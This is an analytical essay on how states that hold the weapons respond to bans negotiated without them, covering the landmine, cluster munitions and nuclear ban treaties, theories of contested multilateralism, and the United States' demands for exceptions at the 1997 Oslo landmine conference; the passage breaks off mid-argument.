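# How major powers respond to weapons bans negotiated without them

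## Weapons bans negotiated without the major powers

A weapons ban is a treaty whose members promise not to use, make, store or pass on one kind of weapon. Since 1997 governments have concluded three such treaties without the states that hold most of the weapons they ban. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers antipersonnel landmines, which go off when a person steps on or touches them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) of 2008 covers bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. The third is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 (TPNW, or nuclear ban treaty). A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia, China and India have joined none of these three.

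Some of the absent powers have still worked against the bans. The United States, for example, asked for exceptions while other states were writing the landmine treaty, and later backed a weaker agreement on cluster munitions. These responses are easier to understand given that each ban began when talks in an established forum stalled.

### How the CCW decides

For landmines and cluster munitions, that forum was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the convention and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. One protocol prohibits weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body. Others deal with mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded ordnance left after a war. A state joins the convention and consents to the protocols separately, which is why a UN General Assembly resolution on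 the CCW urges non-members to join and members to accept the protocols they have not yet accepted. The design is attractive because members can add a protocol when a new weapon causes alarm, without reopening the rest of the treaty.

But they can add one only by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who both work at the UN's disarmament office, describe consensus in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as the absence of a formal objection. This is easier to reach than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can let it through and put its reservations on record. The United States did so in July 2025, when it let a UN working group on cyber security adopt its final report but dissociated itself from several paragraphs. In a consensus forum, any one participant can block a decision. When a decision fails there, some government has chosen to object even though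 it could have recorded its reservations instead.

A new protocol requires several such decisions. Members must first agree on a mandate, which fixes what the negotiators may work on and whether the result may be legally binding. Then they must agree on the wording, and finally on adoption. One objection at any stage stops the process or sends it into another year of discussion. Objecting to the mandate is easiest, because no draft exists yet and the objector never has to reject a specific rule in public. Even a mandate that passes can leave room for later objections. The CCW's current mandate on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) has experts formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). A reluctant state can therefore still object to the content or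 to making it binding.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much opposition there is. Ebo and Prizeman point out that several states may share an objection but let one delegation voice it, which makes the objection look as if it came from only one state.

The consensus rule is defensible because arms agreements affect the security of every state that signs them, and many governments doubt that an agreement will work if the states with the weapons have not accepted it. In the CCW, Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with bringing in a wide range of states, including the militarily strong ones, and blame it for the lack of substantive progress. Both judgments seem right, and the two effects are hard to separate, since the major powers attend partly because nobody can outvote them. Other states can also use the veto, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban did in 2011 to defeat a weaker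 protocol.

### Three ways around a blocked forum

A breakaway process is a treaty negotiation that willing states start outside the established forum because a few states block agreement there.

The first of the three grew out of the CCW's first review conference, which ran from 1995 into 1996. Campaigners and a number of governments hoped for a ban on antipersonnel mines, but the conference could agree only on a revision of the CCW's mines protocol. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025), from a later meeting of that protocol's members, dates the revision to 3 May 1996. The revised protocol prohibits antipersonnel mines that detectors cannot find and, outside fenced, marked and monitored areas, those that do not destroy or deactivate themselves. It left other antipersonnel mines legal. Canada then announced that it would host a strategy conference in Ottawa on a global ban, and the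 Ottawa process takes its name from that meeting. After a follow-up in Brussels, Norway opened the formal negotiations in Oslo on 1 September 1997. The hosts had borrowed their rules of procedure from the conference that wrote the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, so a two-thirds majority could decide where consensus proved impossible.

Cluster munitions followed much the same path ten years later. The CCW's members had adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but it placed no specific limits on cluster munitions. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired some four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, according to a UN estimate cited in *Banning Cluster Munitions* by The Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. As many as a million failed to explode. At the CCW's review conference that November, about two dozen states proposed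 a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States blocked it with British support, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36. The Monitor lists Russia among the strong opponents. On 17 November, the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start negotiations elsewhere.

The Oslo process moved quickly. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states at its first conference declared that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. States revised successive drafts at meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

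Two features of the Dublin conference explain much of its speed. To take part fully, a state first had to endorse a declaration accepting the existing draft as the basis for negotiation; 20 others came as observers without that commitment. Changing the draft required two-thirds of the participants, or 72 votes if all 107 voted, so a state that disliked the ban could not block it just by objecting, as it could in the CCW. The Monitor reports that the conference never held a vote, but delegates knew that it could, and Britain, France and Germany, which had all pushed for a looser text, shifted their positions sharply just before or during the negotiations.

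Nuclear weapons have a different forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus. Its last substantive negotiation produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but Australia had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, where states can vote, to get it adopted. India voted against it. Since then the Conference's members have disagreed about which topics should come first, and a single state's refusal to open talks on one topic has often prolonged the deadlock. Governments without nuclear weapons could also raise disarmament at the review conferences of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose sixth article commits the parties to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. The rules there permit a vote on substance, but as Ebo and Prizeman note, no review conference has ever used one to adopt a decision, because most states thought a divided result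 would carry little political weight.

Supporters of a ban went to the UN General Assembly. It first set up a working group that had to seek general agreement but did not have to reach it, and then mandated a negotiating conference in 2017 that could decide by vote. On 7 July that conference adopted the nuclear ban treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against, saying that the draft clashed with its obligations to the alliance and lacked adequate verification. None of the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers took part.

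| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | CCW conference of 1995–96 limits mines but does not ban them | United States and others refuse a CCW mandate, November 2006 | Long deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament |
| Forum | Ottawa process, 1996–97 | Oslo process, 2006–08 | UN negotiating conference, 2017 |
| Voting rule | Two-thirds majority if consensus fails | Two-thirds majority to change the draft | Consensus sought, voting possible |
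| Adoption | September 1997 | May 2008 | July 2017 |
| Entry into force | 1999 | 2010 | 2021 |
| Parties, late 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 |
| Main holdouts | United States, Russia, China, India, South Korea | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | All nuclear-armed states; NATO members without nuclear weapons |

The landmine figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and already accounts for five recent withdrawals. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* gives 112 parties for the cluster munitions treaty. Some counts are higher because they include states that have signed but not yet ratified. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) gives 124 members, which matches the 112 parties plus the 12 signatories in Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*. For the nuclear treaty, UA.News' *First nuclear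 weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports the count the General Assembly's president gave on 30 November, which was 75 parties and 26 other signatories.

The nuclear case fits the definition of a breakaway process a little awkwardly, since the talks took place inside the United Nations, but the organisers did abandon the consensus rule and leave the forum that applied it. By contrast, supporters of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty moved only the final vote to another forum. After Iran, North Korea and Syria objected at the final conference, the supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Every state had negotiated under the consensus rule until the end, so the text already contained the compromises that the rule had forced.

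A larger difference is how much a ban can do without the major powers. Many members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties had stocks of their own to destroy, so those treaties had practical effects from the day they came into force. No member of the nuclear ban treaty has a warhead to destroy. Ebo and Prizeman make roughly this distinction. They think flexible voting could plausibly win broad support for some rules of humanitarian law, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the possessors' consent. Supporters of the nuclear ban would reply that stigma works slowly, and that waiting for consent had produced nothing for twenty years. The disagreement matters for judging the holdouts because a government that expects a ban to have no effect has little reason to fight it.

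### Holdouts and counter-strategies

A holdout is a state that stays outside the ban and has large stocks of the weapon or some other large stake in it. A small country that has never owned cluster bombs and has not yet ratified the ban on them is not a holdout. Most NATO members have no nuclear weapons, but they have a stake in them because they rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The Netherlands voted against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 largely for that reason.

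A counter-strategy is a deliberate act by a holdout to prevent, weaken, replace or limit the effects of a breakaway ban. The act must be directed at the treaty's text, at states that have joined or might join, or at the role the treaty would otherwise fill. Refusing to join or continuing to use the weapon is not enough. Russia, for example, has stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, has used the weapons in Ukraine and, as Reuters reports, has long maintained that they are lawful and that the harm comes from improper use. This conduct hurts people and may weaken the norm, but none of it, taken alone, is aimed at the treaty or its members.

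Speeches against a ban can be hard to classify as either ordinary refusal or counter-strategy. In October 2017 France told a General Assembly committee that the nuclear ban treaty "will not lead to any weapons being dismantled" and that it deepened political divisions. It is normal for a government to explain its own refusal. It is pursuing a counter-strategy when it asks other governments to refuse too, especially if it attaches a penalty to joining.

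Within about a year, the United States went from causing a breakaway process on cluster munitions to responding to it. In November 2006, before any such process existed, it blocked a CCW mandate on the weapons, which led to the Oslo process. In 2007 it changed course and called for the kind of CCW mandate it had just refused. Article 36 describes the change as a reaction to Oslo, and The Monitor adds that opponents of a ban wanted the CCW talks as an alternative, if only for diplomatic cover.

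Both organisations campaigned for the ban, so their claims about American motives deserve some caution. The United States may have had more innocent reasons for its shift. The war in Lebanon had changed many governments' views, and some states inside the Oslo process also said they would rather work in the CCW. Still, the United States had opposed such negotiations since 2000 and dropped its opposition only once a rival process was under way, which is hard to explain without Oslo. In harder cases, a fair test is whether the government would have done the same thing had nobody been negotiating a ban.

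The acts that pass this test fall into six kinds, and one government may use several at once:

- Demanding exceptions: asking the negotiators for a carve-out, which is treaty text that exempts a place, a weapon type or an activity from the general prohibition.
- Offering a rival instrument: promoting a weaker agreement on the same weapon as an alternative to the ban.
- Lobbying allies: pressing friendly governments to stay out of the ban, or to loosen it from the inside.
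- Securing an interoperability clause: obtaining text that lets members of the ban go on operating with the armed forces of states outside it.
- Adopting a substitute policy: making a national rule on the weapon, which the same government can revoke, and presenting it as a reason not to join.
- Stalling in a consensus forum: keeping the subject in a body where any one participant can block a decision, so that a binding result comes late, comes out weak or never comes.

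## Why powerful states build rival institutions, and when

Offering a rival instrument needs more explanation than the other five counter-strategies, because a government that dislikes a ban could just ignore it. Lobbying an ally takes a few diplomats and a national policy takes one signature, but a rival agreement takes years to negotiate and, if it succeeds, places new obligations on the state that proposed it. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) offers a general explanation: powerful states often act through institutions because doing so brings them support, resources and legitimacy that they would lack alone.

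By contested multilateralism they mean using one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. They set three conditions:

- An institution with a mission and established rules already exists in the field.
- A dissatisfied coalition shifts its activity to a different institution, either an existing one or one it creates.
- The rules or practices there conflict with the established ones, or significantly modify them.

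The conflict must also be between institutions. Morse and Keohane count contradictory resolutions from the UN Security Council and the General Assembly as a disagreement inside the United Nations.

A dissatisfied coalition cannot change the existing rules without an outside option, meaning another institution that it could use or build. A coalition with such an option can expect concessions, because the existing institution would lose authority if the coalition turned to the alternative. According to Morse and Keohane, concessions may still fail to come if the other members do not believe the threat to leave or if a veto player (anyone able to block the change) refuses.

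They illustrate disbelief with the Security Council's sanctions on people linked to Al-Qaida, who had almost no way to contest a listing. Early in 2008 an adviser to the European Court of Justice signalled that the court might strike down the European rules applying the sanctions. The Council did little, and the court struck down the rules later that year. The Council appointed an ombudsperson to review listings only after the ruling. In 2011 it strengthened the role, so that when she recommends removing a name, the sanctions committee can overrule her only by consensus.

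The cluster munitions case looks more like a veto. By the time the United States and Britain blocked the CCW mandate in 2006, the landmine ban had already shown that states could negotiate a ban outside the CCW.

Morse and Keohane suggest that unanimity rules should make contested multilateralism more likely, but they do not test this, and nearly all their cases are ones where contestation occurred. The CCW's record supports them only in part. Two breakaway bans grew out of it, but its members also agreed on protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war under the same unanimity rule. A veto probably drives states out only when someone uses it on a subject those states care about deeply.

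### Shifting a regime or creating one

Regime shifting is one of two forms of contested multilateralism. A coalition moves an issue to an existing institution with a more favourable mandate or decision rule, and uses that institution to challenge the original one. Morse and Keohane take the term "regime shifting" from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who developed it in his work on intellectual property.

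In the early 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent protection. The World Intellectual Property Organization gave every country one vote, and developing countries there were asking for weaker standards, so the rich countries took the subject to the world trade negotiations. Developing countries expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but in 1994 they had to accept a broad agreement on intellectual property or lose the tariff cuts that came with it. As Helfer describes in *Regime Shifting* (2004), developing countries and their allies then took intellectual property into four other sets of institutions, on biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where they questioned the existing rules and generated new ones.

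In competitive regime creation, the coalition builds the new institution itself. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but the law of the sea provided no grounds for seizing the cargo, and the ship sailed on two days later. The United States was poorly placed to seek an amendment to the convention on the law of the sea, which its Senate had never approved. In May 2003 Washington and ten partners launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting such shipments, partly through agreements that let members board each other's ships. By late 2012 more than 100 states were taking part, though not China or India.

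Morse and Keohane put the landmine and cluster munitions bans in this second category, and note that the coalitions behind them used the method against the dominant military powers. This fits a little awkwardly with their account, which treats state power as a major source of outside options. The bans were probably possible because a humanitarian ban needs less power than a patent regime. Countries that join a ban can destroy their own stocks without anyone else's cooperation, whereas the rich countries needed developing countries to enforce patents.

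### Counter-institutionalization, forum shopping and exit

The political scientist Michael Zürn uses a broader term, counter-institutionalization, for practices by which states see institutions "weakened or challenged via the use of other international institutions" (quoted in Pegram 2019, a review of Zürn's *A Theory of Global Governance*). The term covers both regime shifting and competitive regime creation. Zürn's chapter *Counter-Institutionalization in the Global Governance System* argues that established powers build and use parallel forums especially when the dominant institution gives each state one vote.

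The patent case fits this well. So does the behaviour of holdouts on cluster munitions, except that they already had a forum they liked, the CCW. Those that wanted a different agreement therefore did not need to found a new body.

Forum shopping is a looser term. Morse and Keohane treat it as another name for an aspect of the same phenomenon, but a narrower definition is useful. A government with a trade complaint can sometimes choose between a global and a regional tribunal. It is forum shopping if it picks the one where it expects to win and leaves the other's rules alone, and regime shifting if it wants to use the result to change or undermine those rules.

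Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, credits Morse and Keohane with showing that dissatisfied actors rarely leave an institution and instead try to establish counter-institutions. Canada and Norway stayed in the CCW while they led the processes outside it. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, 2024), a study of American policy on world trade, also distinguishes building counter-institutions from withdrawing, criticizing an institution publicly, and subverting it from within. A holdout cannot leave a ban because it never joined.

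### Is the holdout's reply the same thing?

A breakaway ban is contested multilateralism by states that are mostly weaker than the ones they challenge. It is less clear whether the holdout's response also counts. The definition does not rule this out, since both the original move and the response in the patent dispute were regime shifting. For cluster munitions, whether the response counts depends on the date.

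When the United States called for a CCW mandate in 2007, no ban existed yet, so it had no institution to challenge. Its proposal looks more like the concession that Morse and Keohane expect once a coalition has a credible outside option. Faude and Parizek (2020) help explain why such a concession might come so late. They argue that contested multilateralism is burdensome, so a group that takes it on shows how determined it is. Their analysis concerns coalitions led by a major power, but the states in the Oslo process, which had no such leader, may have shown their determination in the same way.

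By 2011 the Convention on Cluster Munitions was in force, and the CCW's members were considering a draft protocol that would have set weaker rules for the same weapon. All three conditions now held, with the ban as the institution under challenge. The United States had been in the CCW all along, so it could fairly be described as defending the older institution rather than shifting to another one. But a government that had joined neither agreement would still have faced two conflicting sets of rules, one of them promoted as an alternative to the other.

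In 2007 the coalition had to judge whether the offer was sincere. An established institution can absorb a challenger and then let it decline. In 1990 UNICEF, the World Bank and others founded the Children's Vaccine Initiative because they thought the World Health Organization (WHO) was handling vaccine development badly. The WHO resisted, then made the initiative a subordinate part of itself, gave priority to its own programmes and announced in 1999 that it would close the initiative. In 2000 supporters started again outside the WHO with what is now the vaccine alliance Gavi.

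*Varieties of contested multilateralism* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2016) distinguishes challengers that dislike an institution's policies from those that dislike its polity, meaning the way it distributes authority. In one of the paper's examples of a policy dispute, Norway objected to a ban and responded much as a holdout from a weapons ban might. In 1992 it set up a commission on marine mammals with Iceland and Greenland because the International Whaling Commission kept its moratorium on whaling. The states that went outside the CCW to ban cluster munitions, while remaining members of it, had both complaints, since the rules were weak and any member could veto better ones. A new CCW protocol could strengthen the rules but would leave the veto in place.

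The other five counter-strategies are not contested multilateralism. A holdout that demands exceptions or an interoperability clause is arguing over the ban's own text. Lobbying is mostly bilateral, a substitute policy is unilateral, and stalling takes place inside a single institution. Like a rival instrument, however, all five affect the states that are still deciding whether to join the ban.

### An ally's choice

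A simple model with invented numbers illustrates that effect. Suppose an ally of the holdout is deciding whether to sign a ban. Let B be what the ally gains by signing, such as fewer civilian casualties and credit with voters. Let C be the harm signing does to its alliance, such as awkward joint operations and an annoyed protector. The ally signs if B is greater than C.

| Situation | B | C | B − C | Ally |
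|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban as drafted | 10 | 6 | 4 | Signs |
| Pressure adds 5 to the cost | 10 | 11 | −1 | Stays out |
| Carve-out cuts the original cost to 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | Signs |
| Carve-out and pressure | 10 | 7 | 3 | Signs |
| Rival instrument takes 5 from the benefit | 5 | 6 | −1 | Stays out |
| Rival instrument and carve-out | 5 | 2 | 3 | Signs |

Pressure works by raising C. The carve-out brings the ally back even under pressure, but if it lets the ally store the holdout's weapons or take part in operations where the holdout uses them, the ban restrains the holdout less.

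A rival instrument lowers B because the ally can get part of what it wanted without offending anyone. Its government joins the weaker agreement and tells voters that it has acted. But B falls only to the extent that the agreement gives the ally what it wanted. An ally that mainly wants the whole class of weapons gone gains little from an agreement that leaves most of them legal, so its B barely falls.

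Pressure and a rival institution can keep an ally out of a ban together even when each is too weak alone. Suppose the ally's benefit from joining, B, is 10 and the drawbacks, C, are 6. Pressure that raises C to 9 fails because B is still larger, and a rival that lowers B to 7 fails for the same reason. With both, B is 7 and C is 9, so the ally stays out. Carve-outs widen the margin of B over C, which makes later pressure or a later rival less likely to work. A holdout therefore does best to decide early whether it wants its allies outside the ban or inside it with carve-outs.

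Whether the holdout should pressure an ally or seek a carve-out depends on how much it loses from each. Suppose it loses 8 when an ally joins the ban as drafted, 3 when the ally joins with the carve-out, and half a point of goodwill for each point of pressure it applies. Stopping an ally with a margin of 4 takes 5 points of pressure, so the holdout loses 2.5, slightly less than it would with the carve-out. Stopping an ally with a margin of 9 takes 10 points, so the holdout would lose 5 and the carve-out is better. A holdout should therefore press wavering allies and seek exceptions for those that are going to sign anyway.

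The cost of pressure also grows with the number of allies, while the cost of negotiating a rival institution is roughly fixed. If a rival costs 20, the same as pressing eight allies with a margin of 4 each, it costs less than pressure when there are nine or more such allies, provided it reduces each ally's benefit by more than 4.

Timing narrows the options further. Stalling takes the least effort before any breakaway begins, because a single objection keeps the ally from having to choose, but it stops working once the coalition has another forum. A carve-out is easiest to get while negotiators are still writing the text, and the holdout must take part in the talks or have a friend who does. After that, the holdout can still apply pressure or build a rival institution. It can adopt a substitute policy at any stage without anyone's consent, though allies who know that the next government can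 revoke the policy should not let it reduce B by much.

### Stigma and domestic politics

The model's most serious omission is stigma. It treats B as fixed, but a ban may make a weapon less acceptable as more states join, which raises B for the next ally and harms holdouts that never sign. Even a member won over by a generous carve-out would then do the holdout some harm. Morse and Keohane allow for this when they write that a coalition of weak states may manage only a symbolic challenge at first and still change preferences over time. Their example is a General Assembly resolution against the International Monetary Fund's loans to South Africa in 1976, which they think may have contributed to later restrictions on such loans. They give this example in a footnote and don't try to separate the resolution's effect from that of everything else that was turning opinion against apartheid.

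The model also treats the ally as a single decision-maker. In practice, a defence ministry may worry mostly about C while members of parliament hear mostly about B, and the result depends on who prevails in the cabinet. Morse and Keohane trace both the landmine and the cluster munitions bans to new pressure from activists, who can use a holdout's lobbying to their advantage. A holdout therefore has good reason to lobby in private. If a leaked threat angers voters enough to add 3 to B, then pressure of 5 leaves 13 against 11, and the ally signs after all.

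Nobody can observe B or C directly, so almost any decision can be made to fit the model afterwards. Better evidence comes from an ally that changed its position soon after one identifiable event, such as the addition of a clause to the draft or a warning from Washington.

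## The United States demand for exceptions at the 1997 landmine negotiations

An exception demand is a holdout's offer to join a ban if the negotiators alter it to fit the holdout's forces. If the other governments refuse, they may lose a member they badly want. The best-documented case is the package of demands that the United States took to Oslo in September 1997, when some 90 governments were finishing the Mine Ban Treaty.

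States can achieve much the same result as an exception by other means. A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty but declares that some rule will not bind it, which leaves the text unchanged for everyone else. A transition period delays a duty for a limited time, usually for any member that wants the delay. A redefinition leaves the ban formally absolute but changes its terms so that it no longer covers a particular weapon. The American package contained a transition period, a redefinition and an exception for one place. These need to be judged separately, since a government that would never accept a permanent exception might reasonably accept a delay.

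### A late arrival

The United States stayed away from most of the Ottawa process. Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process* describes how Clinton had announced in May 1996 that the country would give up "dumb" mines, which stay active indefinitely, by 1999, except for more than a million kept to defend South Korea. It would keep "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, until it had replacements or an international agreement banned them.

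In January 1997 the Clinton administration chose the Conference on Disarmament as its only forum for negotiating a global ban. This was a reasonable choice because Russia and China were members, but the Conference could not agree to start negotiations. *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* reports that on 14 August the Conference's coordinator on landmines said it would not take up the subject until the outcome in Ottawa was clear. Four days later the White House announced it would join the treaty talks in Oslo. Major allies and American campaigners had been pressing it to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Join Talks to End Use of Land Mines*.

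By the time negotiations opened in Oslo in 1997, Austria had circulated three drafts, and 97 states had signed a declaration in Brussels naming a comprehensive ban as an essential element of the treaty. Maslen and Herby, who were in Oslo with the International Committee of the Red Cross, explain in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that only states that supported the declaration could vote there. The United States therefore had to endorse a comprehensive ban before it could argue for exceptions.

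Under the two-thirds rule, 60 of the 90 participants had to back any change to the draft, so 31 could block an amendment. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, credits the African states with forming a large enough bloc to do so. She lists only 26 African participants, so they needed a few allies, but most other delegations also wanted a ban without exceptions.

### What the Americans asked for

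On the first day, 1 September, the United States tabled three amendments that Maslen and Herby cite by their conference numbers.

The first exception the United States sought would have applied to activities in support of a United Nations command by states taking part in that command, wherever such a command had concluded an armistice. The text did not mention Korea, but only Korea fits the description.

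The second exception concerned mixed antitank systems. These scatter antitank mines together with antipersonnel mines, which keep soldiers from walking up and clearing a path for their tanks. The United States first asked for an exception for the antipersonnel mines in these systems. When that failed, it tried to widen the definition of anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with an antitank mine. The treaty permits these devices if they are "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under" the mine. The United States proposed adding "or near", which one negotiator told Velin was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow." The change would have legalised three American systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

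At the start of September 1997, American negotiators called the munitions protecting US antitank mines antipersonnel mines and asked for an exception. On 17 September the White House, in a *Fact Sheet* (1997), called them anti-handling devices. The American position had some merit, because other countries' antitank mines stayed legal with their protective devices, and Britain won an amendment that slightly widened the permitted category. The coordinator of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, in a brief for the Institute for Policy Studies, answers that those devices are legal only if they respond to an intentional act, but concedes that the treaty's members had not settled what counts as one.

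The third amendment would have exempted mines on a member's territory that the member did not own. It was the only demand that would have helped the United States even if it never joined the treaty, because allies that joined could have continued to store American mines.

Two more demands, a nine-year deferral and a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked, do not appear among these numbered papers. Leklem reports that in August the administration had presented the deferral as one of two options. The other was to delay the treaty's entry into force until most producers and users of mines had ratified it. The adopted treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, but a member at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. A right to leave on the day of an invasion would have been of little use to an army that had already destroyed its mines, so the withdrawal demand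 made sense mainly alongside the Korea exception or the deferral.

Accounts often describe the package as having five parts, but they disagree about one of them. The Institute for Policy Studies identifies it as permission to sign with reservations. Leklem and the Arms Control Association instead list stronger verification or transparency, which would have tightened the treaty. The conference papers support a third candidate, the amendment on foreign-owned mines. Maslen and Herby record attempts to weaken or delete the article against reservations, but they attribute them to "several States" without naming the United States. The claim about reservations may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the amendment.

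### How long the deferral would have lasted

Accounts differ on when the nine-year deferral sought by the United States would have begun. Officials quoted in The Independent's *US offers compromise on global landmine ban* (1997) counted from signature, which would have taken the deferral to December 2006. Cloud, in *Clinton Spurns Global Ban On Land Mines*, counts from ratification and adds the treaty's ten-year period for clearing minefields, which gives a delay of up to 19 years. Clinton's own account favours the officials' version, because he set 2006 as the target for replacing the mines in Korea and said this was the period his negotiators had sought in Oslo.

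The deferral and the clearance period add up only if the second starts when the first ends. The treaty gives each member ten years to clear its mined areas, starting when the treaty enters into force for that state. If the United States had been among the first members, in March 1999, its deadline would have been March 2009. A deferral that ended in December 2006 and left that deadline unchanged would not have delayed clearance. If the ten years had instead started when the deferral ended, the deadline would have been December 2016. The Arms Control Association describes the offer as covering "certain treaty provisions", with continued stockpiling in Korea as one effect.

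Clearance may not have been the main issue for American mines. Pentagon officials said that the United States kept its mines for Korea in warehouses near the border and would lay them only if an invasion looked imminent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. The treaty sets a separate four-year deadline for destroying stored mines, so even on the longest reading the United States would have had 13 years to destroy them rather than 19. Clinton, however, said that "our" mines were already in place along the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Whichever government controlled those mines would have had to clear them if it joined the treaty.

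### The last week in Oslo

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, the administration told its allies that it would drop the exception for Korea and would sign if any country could choose to defer the ban on laying new mines for nine years. Officials pointed out that the CCW's 1996 mines protocol allowed a deferral of the same length. The offer strained relations between the White House and the service chiefs, according to a Financial Times analysis quoted by RFE/RL.

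Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, and Japan wanted a deferral of its own. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to suggest that he drop every demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the firmest supporters of the ban denounced the idea.

The conference considered a general transition period, and The Independent mentions talk of two years. Maslen and Herby write that the United States did not think the proposed provision would be enough for it to join early, and that the issue was then dropped. Saying that the conference simply refused a delay is therefore a little misleading, because the two sides were also bargaining over its length and the Americans still wanted to keep their antitank systems.

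On 16 September the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension to look for support, and the conference granted it (ICRC, *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, 1997). The next day Eric Newsom, who led the American delegation, announced that he had found no support for either the nine-year exception for Korea or the exemption for certain types of mine. Delegates then agreed to the text without voting on the American proposals, and formally adopted it on 18 September.

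Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, explained the U.S. refusal a few hours after negotiators agreed on the text. He reduced the package to two requests, an adequate transition period and the right to keep the antitank systems. He said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position three times to bring the United States closer to the other countries, and that the offer was still open. He also announced American measures outside the treaty, including the search for replacements.

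Clinton's requests for a deferral and an antitank exemption suggest that Korea was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the hardest one to remove. The deferral would have expired, but the exemption had no end date and applied everywhere. Clinton told reporters that he could never agree to give up the antitank weapons he thought most effective. Chrétien's proposal for a deferral alone would have required the United States to give them up after nine years.

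### Did the defence of Korea need the mines?

The United States argued that it needed mines in Korea because some 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, with Seoul only 27 miles away. Mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. A Pentagon spokesman acknowledged that "Land mines don't stop troops; all they do is slow them down." The United States also argued that the mines would not endanger villagers, because there were no villages in the demilitarized zone.

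Clinton gave no estimate of how many soldiers the mines would save. A South Korean official said only that they "could greatly reduce human casualties." Without figures, the claim that the mines would save lives is hard to test, because their military value would depend heavily on whether they delayed an attack by an hour or a day.

Two months before Oslo, critics of the American position published a study based on US Army archives from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Human Rights Watch's *In Its Own Words* (1997), written with the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, concluded that neither the defence of Korea nor the safety of American troops depended on antipersonnel mines. Its chapter on the Korean War reports that field commanders expected unmarked minefields to injure their own men. An Army manual allowed such fields only if the unit was going to abandon the ground or could accept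 the losses from crossing it again. Snow and frost also made mines behave erratically.

FCNL, a Quaker lobby group, quotes General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, as saying in 1995, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." It also cites a 2002 report by Congress's auditors on the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon gave the auditors no data showing that American mines had caused enemy casualties or limited enemy movement.

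These records weaken the Pentagon's case but don't refute it. Unmarked mines laid in haste by a retreating army in 1950 are a poor guide to marked fields prepared over decades, or to self-deactivating mines. The Gulf War was mostly an offensive campaign, in which mines are less useful. Human Rights Watch also counts nearly 100,000 US Army casualties from mines since 1942. That total is strong evidence of the danger mines pose to American soldiers, but it doesn't separate the Army's own mines from the enemy's, so it can't show whether laying them is worthwhile.

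Two other facts count against the claim that the Korea exception was essential. South Korea was not joining, so its army could go on using mines even if the United States signed the treaty, although the ban on assisting others would have complicated joint plans. The administration also offered to give up the exception after nine years, so it evidently thought something else could replace the mines, even if it did not yet know what.

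### Would a treaty with exceptions have saved more lives?

Clinton argued that the world would never solve the landmine problem until the producers stopped making, selling and using mines, and that the United States was unusually well placed to persuade them. From there it is a short step to saying that the conference should have accepted the American terms. That argument needs three premises:

1. With its exceptions granted, the United States would actually have joined.
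2. Its membership would have prevented casualties that its own policies would not have prevented anyway.
3. The exceptions would not have led other states to keep or lay so many mines that they cancelled out the gain.

It is uncertain whether the United States would have joined the treaty if it had been granted only more time in Korea. Close observers told Velin that the United States was not ready to sign, and the Senate would also have had to consent. In *Senate Executive Report 105-21*, the Foreign Relations Committee calls both more time in Korea and the use of smart mines to protect antitank minefields "critical exceptions". Clinton might have signed a treaty that granted only the extra time, and the Senate might then have rejected it.

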